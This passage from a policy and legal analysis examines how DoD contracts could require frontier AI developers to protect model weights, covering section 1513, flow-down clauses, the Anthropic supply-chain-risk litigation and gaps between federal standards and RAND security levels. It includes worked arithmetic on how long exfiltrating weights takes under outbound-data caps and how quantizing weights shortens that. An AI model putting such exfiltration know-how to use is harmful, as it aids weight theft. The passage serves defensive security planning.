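The contract rule that section 1513 requires DoD to write would start from a broader definition than "the model supplied." That definition covers an AI system "acquired" by DoD and components such as its weights, training data and methods, but the text in AGORA does not define "acquired."

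The stronger reading seems to be that DoD acquires whatever it buys by contract, including remote access to a model. The FAR defines "acquisition" to include buying or leasing services as well as supplies. Section 1513 also applies to companies that host or deploy covered technology under an agreement with DoD, which fits a purchase of remote access. On a narrower reading, DoD acquires a system only when it receives a copy, so remote access would fall outside the rule even if the military relied on the model every day. A developer defending that reading could argue that "hosting" refers to cloud companies that store DoD's own copies.

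The broad reading would change the answer in most of the five cases. The definition refers to a system's "numerical parameters" rather than to a particular copy, which supports protecting the commercial copies too. The base weights of a tuned model would count as a component involved in its development. A model available only through remote access would be covered. An open-weight model would also be covered technology, mainly to protect it against tampering. If DoD bought through an intermediary, the developer would still be bound only by a flow-down term or its own agreement with DoD.

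The act's list of components includes information and software but not computers. DoD could still include the training cluster, because the list is not exhaustive and the cluster holds the data and methods that the rule must protect. A successor model is outside the definition until DoD acquires it, but the developer will probably build it with much of the earlier system's code, data and methods, which would already be protected as components of that system.

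A developer could make a better objection based on the definition of a covered entity, which must develop, deploy, store or host the technology "under" its agreement with DoD. A developer that trained its model earlier with its own money only deploys the model under the agreement, so it could ask DoD to tailor its duties to deployment. The 2025 prototype agreements weaken this objection because the developers agreed to keep refining their models for DoD. DoD could avoid the dispute by stating in its rule that a company deploying a model must also protect the components it holds.

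### Flow-down through the AI supply chain

The government may get even an important model through another company's contract, as when Claude reached classified users through Palantir. It then has to rely on the prime contractor to pass its terms to the developer.

GSA's June 2026 draft of its AI clause would have passed duties down to developers because of their role, while the final clause passes them only to subcontractors that handle government data. The June approach suits weight security better, because a developer holds the original weights whether or not it sees government data, but it needs an exception for open models. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that host no service, which is reasonable for a duty to keep weights secret. The final clause has a narrower exception. According to FedScoop, a prime contractor need not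 pass down the foreign-control terms if the model's developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data, but publishing only the weights does not qualify.

A prime contractor would take a serious risk by promising to protect weights that another company holds. The Legal 500 points out that a contractor using someone else's model may depend on the provider even to learn of security incidents. If the developer won't accept the duty to protect the weights, the prime contractor has to decline the work, charge for the risk or choose another model. Choosing another model would put some pressure on developers if a comparable one is available on better terms.

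The government could avoid the chain by signing a short security agreement directly with the developer before allowing any prime contractor to offer the developer's model. One agreement could then cover every route through which agencies buy that model. This would work only if the developer wanted government sales enough to sign, even if other companies did the selling.

DoD already wants to check prices throughout its contractors' supply chains. In an August 18, 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told contracting officers to seek "full transparency throughout all tiers of the supply chain" on commercial contracts worth at least $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026). David Berteau, a former DoD acquisition executive, objected that this and other recent memos show distrust of industry.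 A similar demand for information on how suppliers secure model weights would meet the same objection but affect far fewer suppliers.

### How a company can confine a duty

DoD signed its 2025 prototype agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary of OpenAI. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, and a contract generally binds only the company that signs it. A clause requiring "the contractor" to secure "its systems" would therefore not cover a research cluster owned by another OpenAI company.

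A duty to protect every copy of the weights would be harder to confine this way, because the subsidiary would be promising something only its affiliates could deliver. But if the affiliates failed, DoD's claim would be against the subsidiary, which might have little money of its own. DoD could avoid this by having the parent company sign or guarantee the security terms. It is unclear whether DoD did so in 2025.

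A public-sector subsidiary also has ordinary uses, such as keeping cleared staff and government accounts in one place, so its existence is not evidence that a developer wants to avoid security duties.

A developer can also offer a separate government model. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* lists ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government among the products on GenAI.mil. A reader can't tell from the names whether these products have different weights from the commercial versions or only different settings and servers. If the weights differ, the developer can argue that its duty covers only the government version.

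Few developers would train a government model from scratch, since training alone could cost as much as the ceiling of one of the 2025 agreements. A government model will therefore usually be a tuned version of a commercial one, and a clause that covers "any model from which it derives" will also apply to the base model.

The third method is to draw a narrow system boundary. A developer can accept strict duties for the servers on an agreed list and leave its research cluster off the list, as CMMC and FedRAMP already allow. DoD could prevent this by attaching the duty to the model weights. The clause would then cover any system that held a copy, and the developer could take a system out of scope only by removing the weights from it.

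DoD's other procurement reforms favor limiting contractors' duties to their government work. Federal cost accounting rules can apply to a whole company, but in a memo of September 14, 2026, DoD proposed limiting them to the covered contracts and the shared costs that matter to those contracts, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026). DoD wants to make its contracts more attractive to commercial companies, and a company-wide security clause would work against that aim. Such a clause would therefore need support from officials who consider model theft a military problem.

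### What makes a duty spread

Staff are difficult to divide between government and commercial work because the engineers who fix a model for DoD are often the ones who fix it for everyone else. If a clause requires background checks for anyone who can copy the supplied weights, the developer must either check them all or take away some of their access. Removing access would also make the commercial copies safer.

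Running two security regimes is expensive too, because the company has to duplicate tools, tests and support staff. A company that looks only at cost will apply the stricter rule everywhere if extending it to the rest of the company costs less than keeping the two regimes apart.

In a hypothetical case, a separate login system for government work might cost $5 million a year, while giving every employee a hardware security key might cost $2 million, so the company would give everyone a key. Isolating all its research from the internet might cost $300 million a year in lost time, compared with $40 million for a separate isolated network for government work, so the company would isolate only the government work.

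A company is therefore most likely to extend a contract's security measures to the rest of its work when they are cheap. Much of what RAND suggests for SL4 and SL5 is expensive, so DoD can't rely on companies to extend those measures voluntarily and would have to explicitly require them for the commercial copies.

Prohibitions extend to a developer's commercial work more easily than duties to protect do. Under a DoD instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, AI services that DoD components use to develop proprietary software must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train outside models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That guarantee also applies to the developer's commercial training runs. The developer can easily comply by leaving the data out, without changing how it secures the cluster.

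### The rights DoD seeks in AI systems

DoD is also interested in model weights because it wants to be free to use and change the models it buys. In August 2025, it issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs that expressly covers weights. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* analyzes the guidance for lawyers who advise AI companies. Under the guidance, officials should plan how to secure rights to the weights, training data and supporting documents if a program will retrain a model or move it to another platform. Officials might also want these rights to avoid depending on one supplier or to transfer systems to other contractors or allied forces.

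DoD learned the value of such rights from its experience with aircraft. In 2006, GAO reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots but lacked the necessary rights to technical data. Trope argues that this history explains DoD's concern about supplier control. He criticizes the AI guidance for leaving open who will do the retraining, since a developer might refuse to let a competitor change its model or charge much more for permission. The choice also affects security because it determines which companies hold the weights.

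The Department of Defense (DoD) can have a right to use a model's weights without receiving them. Its *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* explains that the standard DFARS clauses don't require a contractor to deliver technical data or software, so each contract has to order delivery. DoD policy is also to seek only the deliverables and license rights that a program needs, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. An ordinary subscription to a hosted model therefore gives DoD no copy of the weights and probably no right to one.

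Even full rights to one copy of the weights would not oblige the developer to protect its other copies. Taking delivery would settle whether DoD had "acquired" the model, and DoD could test the weights for tampering more thoroughly than through a chat window. But it would also give spies another copy to target, and sharing the weights with other contractors or allies would create more copies. If DoD's main concern is theft, it would do better to negotiate a right to inspect the developer's storage than a right to hold the weights.

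### The "unbiased AI" rules as a precedent

The government has already used purchasing to set terms for the model itself. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI White House imposes transparency requirements*, the order requires agencies to buy only those language models developed under two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. This rule covers how a developer makes its model, even if the model has never handled government data.

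*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memorandum M-26-04, implements the order. Agencies must include the principles in new solicitations for language models and, where practicable, should add them to existing contracts before exercising an option to extend. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about training methods, bias test results, and any training or development outside the United States.

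The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It also does not require agencies to impose the terms on models they get under a free open-source license. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

DoD then issued contract templates on October 20, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice that the AI's answers appear noncompliant, MeriTalk reports. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI, and DoD offices may adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of a purchase.

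These rules show that the government can ask many developers to accept the same contract term about a model, including questions about its training, without an act of Congress. But they reach less far into model development than the order's language suggests. Developers already produce most of the required documents for other customers. Vought also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose model weights, and acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A developer may be able to fix some problems by changing the instructions given to the government's version, without retraining the base model.

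The principles have also been hard to turn into a contract duty. GSA's final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, quoted in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, welcomed the change because she considers the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually." Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, argues that DoD's guidance is broad enough that officials could apply it unevenly and deter smaller companies. Before DoD issued the guidance, Lawfare noted that the administration had not acted on the harsh "repercussions" its science adviser had described for companies selling untruthful models.

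Security terms would be easier to define than bias terms in some respects, since an inspector can judge more objectively whether a server encrypts its weights than whether an answer is ideological. But security terms need to reach much further into the company. An agency can test for bias by questioning the model it uses, and if the answers are acceptable, it has little reason to care about the developer's other copies. It can't test the security of a research cluster that way, and an exposed copy there matters even if the agency's own copy is secure.

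The time allowed for a response would also have to differ. Fifteen business days is reasonable for investigating a biased answer and adjusting the model. But a developer can't get stolen weights back, so a right to demand corrections after a theft would help little. A security clause has to require protections and inspections from the start.

Two features of the "unbiased AI" rules would work well for security terms. Vought told agencies to label the main requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports terminating the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The same label on a security term would help the government in a False Claims Act case, although under *Escobar* the label alone doesn't prove materiality. The government could also require new terms before extending a contract, so that a developer would have to commit to protecting its original weights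 before DoD renewed its agreement.

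## What the government may demand and what developers can refuse

A clause that protects every copy of a model is useful only if the government may lawfully demand it and the developer agrees. In a single negotiated contract, an agency can ask for almost any security term. Imposing the same term on every contractor is legally harder, and a developer can avoid the term by giving up the sale. Anthropic refused a DoD contract term in 2026, and its lawsuits against the government are the best evidence of the possible consequences of refusing.

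### Conditions a president can set without Congress

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, can decide whom to deal with and on what terms. Congress can limit that freedom by statute. Presidents who want the same condition in all federal contracts usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policies they consider necessary for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Judges have disagreed for decades about how much the Act allows.

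In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an order by President Carter that denied large contracts to companies exceeding his voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The court required the order to have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in government purchasing. It found one because lower inflation would eventually reduce what the government paid, even if an agency sometimes had to turn down the lowest bidder. The limits applied to a company's pay and prices generally, so the case offers some support for conditions that apply to a contractor's commercial business.

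The same court set a limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred the government from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labor law allows employers to do this, and the court held that the president could not use purchasing to take that freedom away.

President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 split the appeals courts. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not contractors' workforces. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in April 2023, but Biden ended the mandate the next month and the court later vacated its ruling as moot. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Appeals courts split again over a $15 minimum wage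 for contractors' workers, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2024 and the Tenth and Fifth Circuits upheld.

### A rule for models the government doesn't buy

Suppose a president ordered every company that sells AI to the government to protect all its frontier models at SL4, including those it sells only to other customers or has not released. The case for the order is strongest for the models that agencies use. An attacker who steals one of these models can study it at leisure, find inputs that make it fail, and try them on the government's copy. Protecting every copy of that model therefore improves the quality of what the government buys.

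The link is much weaker for models that no agency uses. If a foreign state steals one, the government's own AI works as well as before and costs the same. The government could reply that agencies will probably buy the model later, or that an intruder who reaches it can also tamper with the models agencies already have. That might be enough under *Kahn*, but probably not under the Sixth Circuit's reading, because the order would mostly change how contractors run their own businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so they could sue in the Ninth Circuit, which took a narrow view of the president's power in the minimum-wage case.

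*Reich* is less of an obstacle, because no federal law gives a developer the right to store its weights insecurely. A developer could still argue that Congress addressed the subject in section 1513, the 2025 provision on AI security for defense contractors, and asked for requirements that fit the technology DoD acquires. DoD doesn't need the 1949 act for the systems it acquires, since section 1513 gives it separate authority for those, but section 1513 is little help with models DoD hasn't acquired.

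The government would also have to follow the procedure in 41 U.S.C. § 1707. A procurement policy with a significant cost for contractors generally can't take effect until 60 days after the government publishes it for comment, and the comment period must last at least 30 days. In urgent circumstances, an agency can act sooner on a temporary basis. A developer facing high costs for new security could argue that a class deviation issued without public comment violates this law.

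When the government buys commercial products or services, a 1994 law limits the clauses it can add, as far as practicable, to those required by law or executive order and those that match standard commercial practice. Few commercial customers ask for protection against state attackers, so a contracting officer could not easily justify an SL4 clause as standard practice. An executive order or section 1513 could justify the clause instead.

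A rule covering every copy of the models agencies use would therefore have a reasonable chance in court, but one that also covered unsold models could easily fail. The government could avoid most of this legal risk by negotiating the broader term separately with each of the few frontier developers, though getting them to agree would be difficult.

### What a defense contract is worth to a developer

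Each of the 2025 prototype agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year when spread over two years. The table compares that annual amount with developers' revenue run rates, which are typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the 2025 figure, as reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The 2026 figures are unconfirmed. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites one source.

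| Company and date | Revenue run rate | Confirmed by the company? | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Yes | About 0.5 percent |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | No | About 0.14 percent |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | No | About 0.15 percent |

The ceiling also overstates the money at stake, because DoD initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. On these figures, no developer would isolate its research cluster just to keep a prototype agreement. If isolation cost $300 million a year in lost time, as in the earlier hypothetical, that would be three times the most DoD could pay.

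But a developer that loses DoD as a customer can lose much more than one agreement. The best evidence is Anthropic's statement, in one of its lawsuits, to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Even $2 billion would be 20 times the annual value of its DoD agreement at the ceiling, and about 3 percent of its reported run rate.

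Most of that loss would have come from other customers. Defense contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and civilian agencies buy it too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, which suggests that official approval or disapproval affects commercial sales. Anthropic had also spent 18 months obtaining a Top Secret facility clearance, which is of little use to a company shut out of classified work.

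Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses on the high side because it was trying to show serious harm. Its estimate also assumed that all the government's measures took effect, including a ban on business with defense contractors that the government later admitted had no basis in statute. Anthropic's revenue reportedly kept growing in 2026 while a narrower exclusion was in force. The threat of exclusion is a much stronger incentive than the contract price, but a fast-growing developer can survive being excluded.

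The government also gives something up when it excludes a leading developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had many other vendors. Yet *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April despite the dispute. A developer with the best model for an urgent task can bargain harder than its share of DoD spending suggests.

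### The terms Anthropic refused

DoD began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and DoD asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

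Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and DoD's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language between December 2025 and early March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help DoD switch to another supplier if it could not accept limits on these uses.

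On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, DoD would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain purchases on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

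The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as DoD up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 4, Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes. The same day, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

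Accounts conflict on whether DoD ended Anthropic's prototype agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that DoD canceled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended, and the judge said the contracts had continued because of her order temporarily blocking the government's measures.

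### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, a federal trial court in California and the D.C. Circuit, because the statutes have different routes for review. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) allows an excluded company to petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

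| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | That an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That a person may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" technology the government buys |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For DoD by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
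| Effect | Permanent injunction against the government's measures | Designation stays in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily on March 26 and permanently in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms.

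DoD had little evidence to support the designation. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although DoD's own regulation required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once DoD has installed it, and that DoD and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

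Lin wrote that DoD was free to replace Anthropic with another vendor. She rejected the company's separate claim that the president had no constitutional authority to order agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, because the company had not argued the point fully enough to prove it. Her ruling therefore leaves open how far a president with a lawful reason can go in ordering agencies not to buy from a company.

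The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to DoD's position throughout. On April 8, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology purchases during a war.

In September, DC Circuit Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld DoD's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing some tasks that government users requested. The judges accepted DoD's worry that a defense system built on Claude might fail when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)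 notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems and that the court read FASCSA as not requiring malicious intent.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that DoD considered essential, while Lin had found that the company's public statements were a major reason. The judges were reviewing measures under different statutes, but the events were much the same. Lin's reading seems stronger, because DoD's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk.

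Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed FASCSA to protect against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk a national security label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also criticizes the ruling for creating uncertainty among contractors. After the August decision, by contrast, Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty DoD faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

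On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by late November.

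For now, Anthropic's victory in California doesn't restore its access to defense work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding. Contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products for government work, report that use, and stop it if DoD tells them to.

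### What the dispute means for security terms

The dispute was over what DoD could do with Claude, not how Anthropic protected it. DoD had already cleared the company for Top Secret work and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The supply-chain-risk designation is therefore no evidence that Anthropic protects its model weights less well than its competitors.

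Developers would probably refuse a security term for different reasons than Anthropic had for insisting on its two restrictions. Anthropic considered those restrictions essential to the company's purpose, so a higher price would not have solved the problem. A security term mainly requires money and time, so DoD could pay part of the cost or allow several years to comply. Negotiations could still fail over measures that slow research, since falling behind a competitor could hurt a developer more than losing DoD's business.

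If a developer refused, the D.C. Circuit's ruling might let DoD designate it a supply-chain risk. DoD's argument would be fairly strong if the developer had refused terms meant to prevent tampering. A foreign state that broke into a poorly protected training cluster could sabotage a model before DoD received it, which is close to the danger that even Henderson thought Congress had in mind. DoD would not need to show that the developer meant any harm.

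The argument is weaker for contract terms meant to prevent the theft of model weights. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will "extract data," but it addresses harm to the technology the government buys and the information that technology handles. If a spy copies weights from a research server, DoD's model keeps working and the theft exposes none of DoD's secrets. A court might accept that the thief could use the stolen copy to plan attacks on DoD's copy, but that argument goes beyond the facts in Anthropic's case.

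A developer in that position would have fewer constitutional defenses than Anthropic. Declining to encrypt a server or admit an inspector is not speech, so the First Amendment would help only if the government was really punishing the company's public statements. The developer could still insist on notice and a chance to answer. Basing the designation on a test by independent assessors would give DoD a better record than Michael's memo provided. It would also reassure developers that they could discuss their security weaknesses in negotiations without giving officials a reason to blacklist them.

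Excluding a developer does not make its models more secure. The weights stay on the same servers, the company saves the cost of compliance, and DoD loses any contractual right to inspect them or hear about a theft. The threat of exclusion can improve security only if the developer gives in, and Anthropic's refusal shows that some won't. A threat that DoD can carry out in steps would be more effective, such as withholding a payment first and declining new work later.

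The lawful penalty is also smaller than the ban Hegseth announced on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government did not defend that ban in the California case. DoD can exclude a developer from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but contractors can still use the developer's model for unrelated commercial work. An excluded developer can therefore keep much of its business.

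### Tillipman's objection to regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the government's approach to military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. An agreement between DoD and one company binds only those two parties, who can change the terms at any time and don't have to disclose them or open them to outside debate. She notes that OpenAI's chief executive announced the March changes to its surveillance terms on social media. The administration is also removing standard procurement rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates.

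She also doubts that developers can enforce limits on how DoD uses their models. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and seek money later. An other transaction agreement may lack even that procedure unless the parties wrote one in. By the time a developer can terminate the agreement, DoD has already used the model in the disputed way.

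Her criticism of enforcement applies less directly to security terms, because the government would be enforcing them against the developer. DoD can withhold money or refuse new work without waiting for a court, but those remedies also come too late once someone has stolen a model.

Her other objections apply fully. Contracts don't bind a frontier developer that sells nothing to the government, and a state attacker can steal that developer's model instead. A future administration could drop the security terms to speed up a purchase, as DoD suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Secrecy is somewhat easier to defend here, since publishing the details of a company's defenses could help attackers. The government could still publish the standard a developer must meet and whether it passed.

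The case for using contracts anyway is that the government can act on them before Congress passes a law. GSA's AI clause took only months, while the Senate's bills on AI suppliers were still in committee. A developer can begin protecting its model weights under a negotiated agreement while Congress is still deciding whether to require this of every developer. Congress could also learn from those early agreements what each measure costs and which ones slow research, which it would need to know to write a good law.

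The rules against job discrimination show that contract conditions can take effect sooner than legislation but are easier to revoke. President Roosevelt barred defense contractors from discriminating by race in 1941, 23 years before Congress extended a similar duty to private employers generally in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the main order on discrimination by federal contractors, which dated from 1965. He could do that without Congress, but the 1964 act remains in force because only Congress can repeal it.

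## How far existing requirements fall short of protection against state attackers

Even if a developer applied the government's existing security rules to every copy of its models, the most capable states could still steal them. Officials wrote those rules mainly for documents, databases and ordinary computer systems, and they lack several measures that RAND recommends for model weights.

Frontier developers seem to be at around SL3 today, though outsiders are largely guessing. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 standard, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at roughly SL3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of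 its limited release. This was less serious than copying the model's weights, but the intruders came in through a supplier, and RAND expects suppliers' security to match the developer's own from SL3 upward.

### The federal requirements beside RAND's levels

RAND placed some federal standards on its scale itself. The other matches in this table are interpretations, and no agency has endorsed them.

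| Requirements | Closest RAND level | Who makes the match | Why they fall short of the whole level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Part of SL3 | RAND, through NIST SP 800-171 | No copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, no expert red team |
| CMMC Level 3 | Part of SL3 | RAND | Adds searches for intruders and yearly penetration tests, but still no special interfaces |
| FedRAMP High | Part of SL4 | RAND | Allows internet-connected services and sets no hardware limit on output |
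| Unclassified national security systems at IL5 | Part of SL4 | Interpretation | Start from FedRAMP High and have much the same gaps |
| IL6 | Parts of SL4 and SL5 | Interpretation | Closed network and cleared staff, but no rules written for weights |
| Top Secret compartmented systems | Part of SL5 | RAND | RAND also wants eight independent layers of security and formal verification of key hardware |

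The *SL5 Control Catalog* evidently treats IL6 as insufficient, since it starts from IL6 but changes some selections and adds new controls. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet published their planned detailed mapping between IL6 and SL5, so the exact gap is not yet known.

The next table compares RAND's recommendations with federal rules on the measures that matter most for protecting model weights. The recommendations come from RAND's 2024 study, and the comparison is an interpretation.

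| Measure | What RAND recommends | What federal rules require | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few and counted copies | Central, restricted storage at SL3; isolated storage at SL4 | Access limits and equipment inventories; IL6 keeps data at approved sites | A count of every copy of a model, including checkpoints |
| Limits on outbound data | Copy-resistant interfaces at SL3; hardware limits at SL4 | Control of data flows; no public internet connection at IL6 | A fixed cap that makes copying a whole model too slow |
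| Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip | At SL4, when available | Encryption in storage and in transit | Protection from an administrator who controls the server while the model runs |
| Vetting of insiders | Insider-threat program at SL3; occasional integrity tests of staff at SL4 | Screening under CMMC and FedRAMP; citizenship and clearances at IL6 | Deep vetting of staff who handle only the commercial copies |
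| Hardware supply chain | Careful sourcing at SL3; code audits at SL4; very few trusted suppliers at SL5 | Little at CMMC Level 2; risk plans at the higher levels | Specific security features in AI chips |
| Physical isolation | Isolated storage at SL4; a fully separate network at SL5, except in production use | Locked premises under CMMC; a closed environment at IL6 | Isolation of the developer's research copies |
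| Adversarial testing | Elite outside team at SL3; attempts to steal the weights at SL4 | Penetration tests at CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High | Testers who try to remove a model |

IL6 comes closest to protecting against state attackers in its rules on staff and isolation, which are stricter than any a developer is likely to adopt for ordinary research. It does much less to prevent the slow transfer of large files out of the network or to secure the chips that process the weights.

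FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of common standards including NIST SP 800-53 and 800-171, explains why the gaps are largest in training clusters. Conventional security inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a data center. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between chips inside the building, too fast for practical inspection, and the connecting hardware has no place to inspect it. The standards also do too little to control access to checkpoints or ensure that nobody has altered them. Operators will also hesitate to stop a run to investigate a suspected intruder, because stopping wastes expensive computing time.

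FAI recommends starting from the strictest SP 800-53 baseline and adding an overlay for AI training. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (draft, July 2026) is a step in that direction, but it offers a gap analysis and basic recommendations rather than a standard the government could enforce through a contract.

### How a cap on outbound data works

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both views are defensible, because the result depends on how much data a system has to send:

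time to copy a model = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

Suppose a hypothetical model's weights fill 2 terabytes. A public service running the model might send out 10 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes, a second. An intruder who took over that whole connection could copy out the weights in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A cap on outbound data low enough to prevent this would also shut down the service.

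A research system might need to send only 25,000 tokens, or 100 kilobytes, a second. If its output were capped at that rate, copying the model would take about 231 days. That is a strong defense if someone is monitoring the system, but an SL5 attacker can spend several years on one operation. The attacker could also round each weight to fewer digits, which might cut the time to about 58 days.

Thiergart and colleagues would therefore set the cap according to the model's size and the expected attacker, and monitor how much data leaves. They suggest keeping data-intensive systems inside the protected area and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave it. Their standard is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal use than as a product. Protection for servers that answer the public has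 to rely more on confidential computing and copy-resistant interfaces.

### Designs, cost and time

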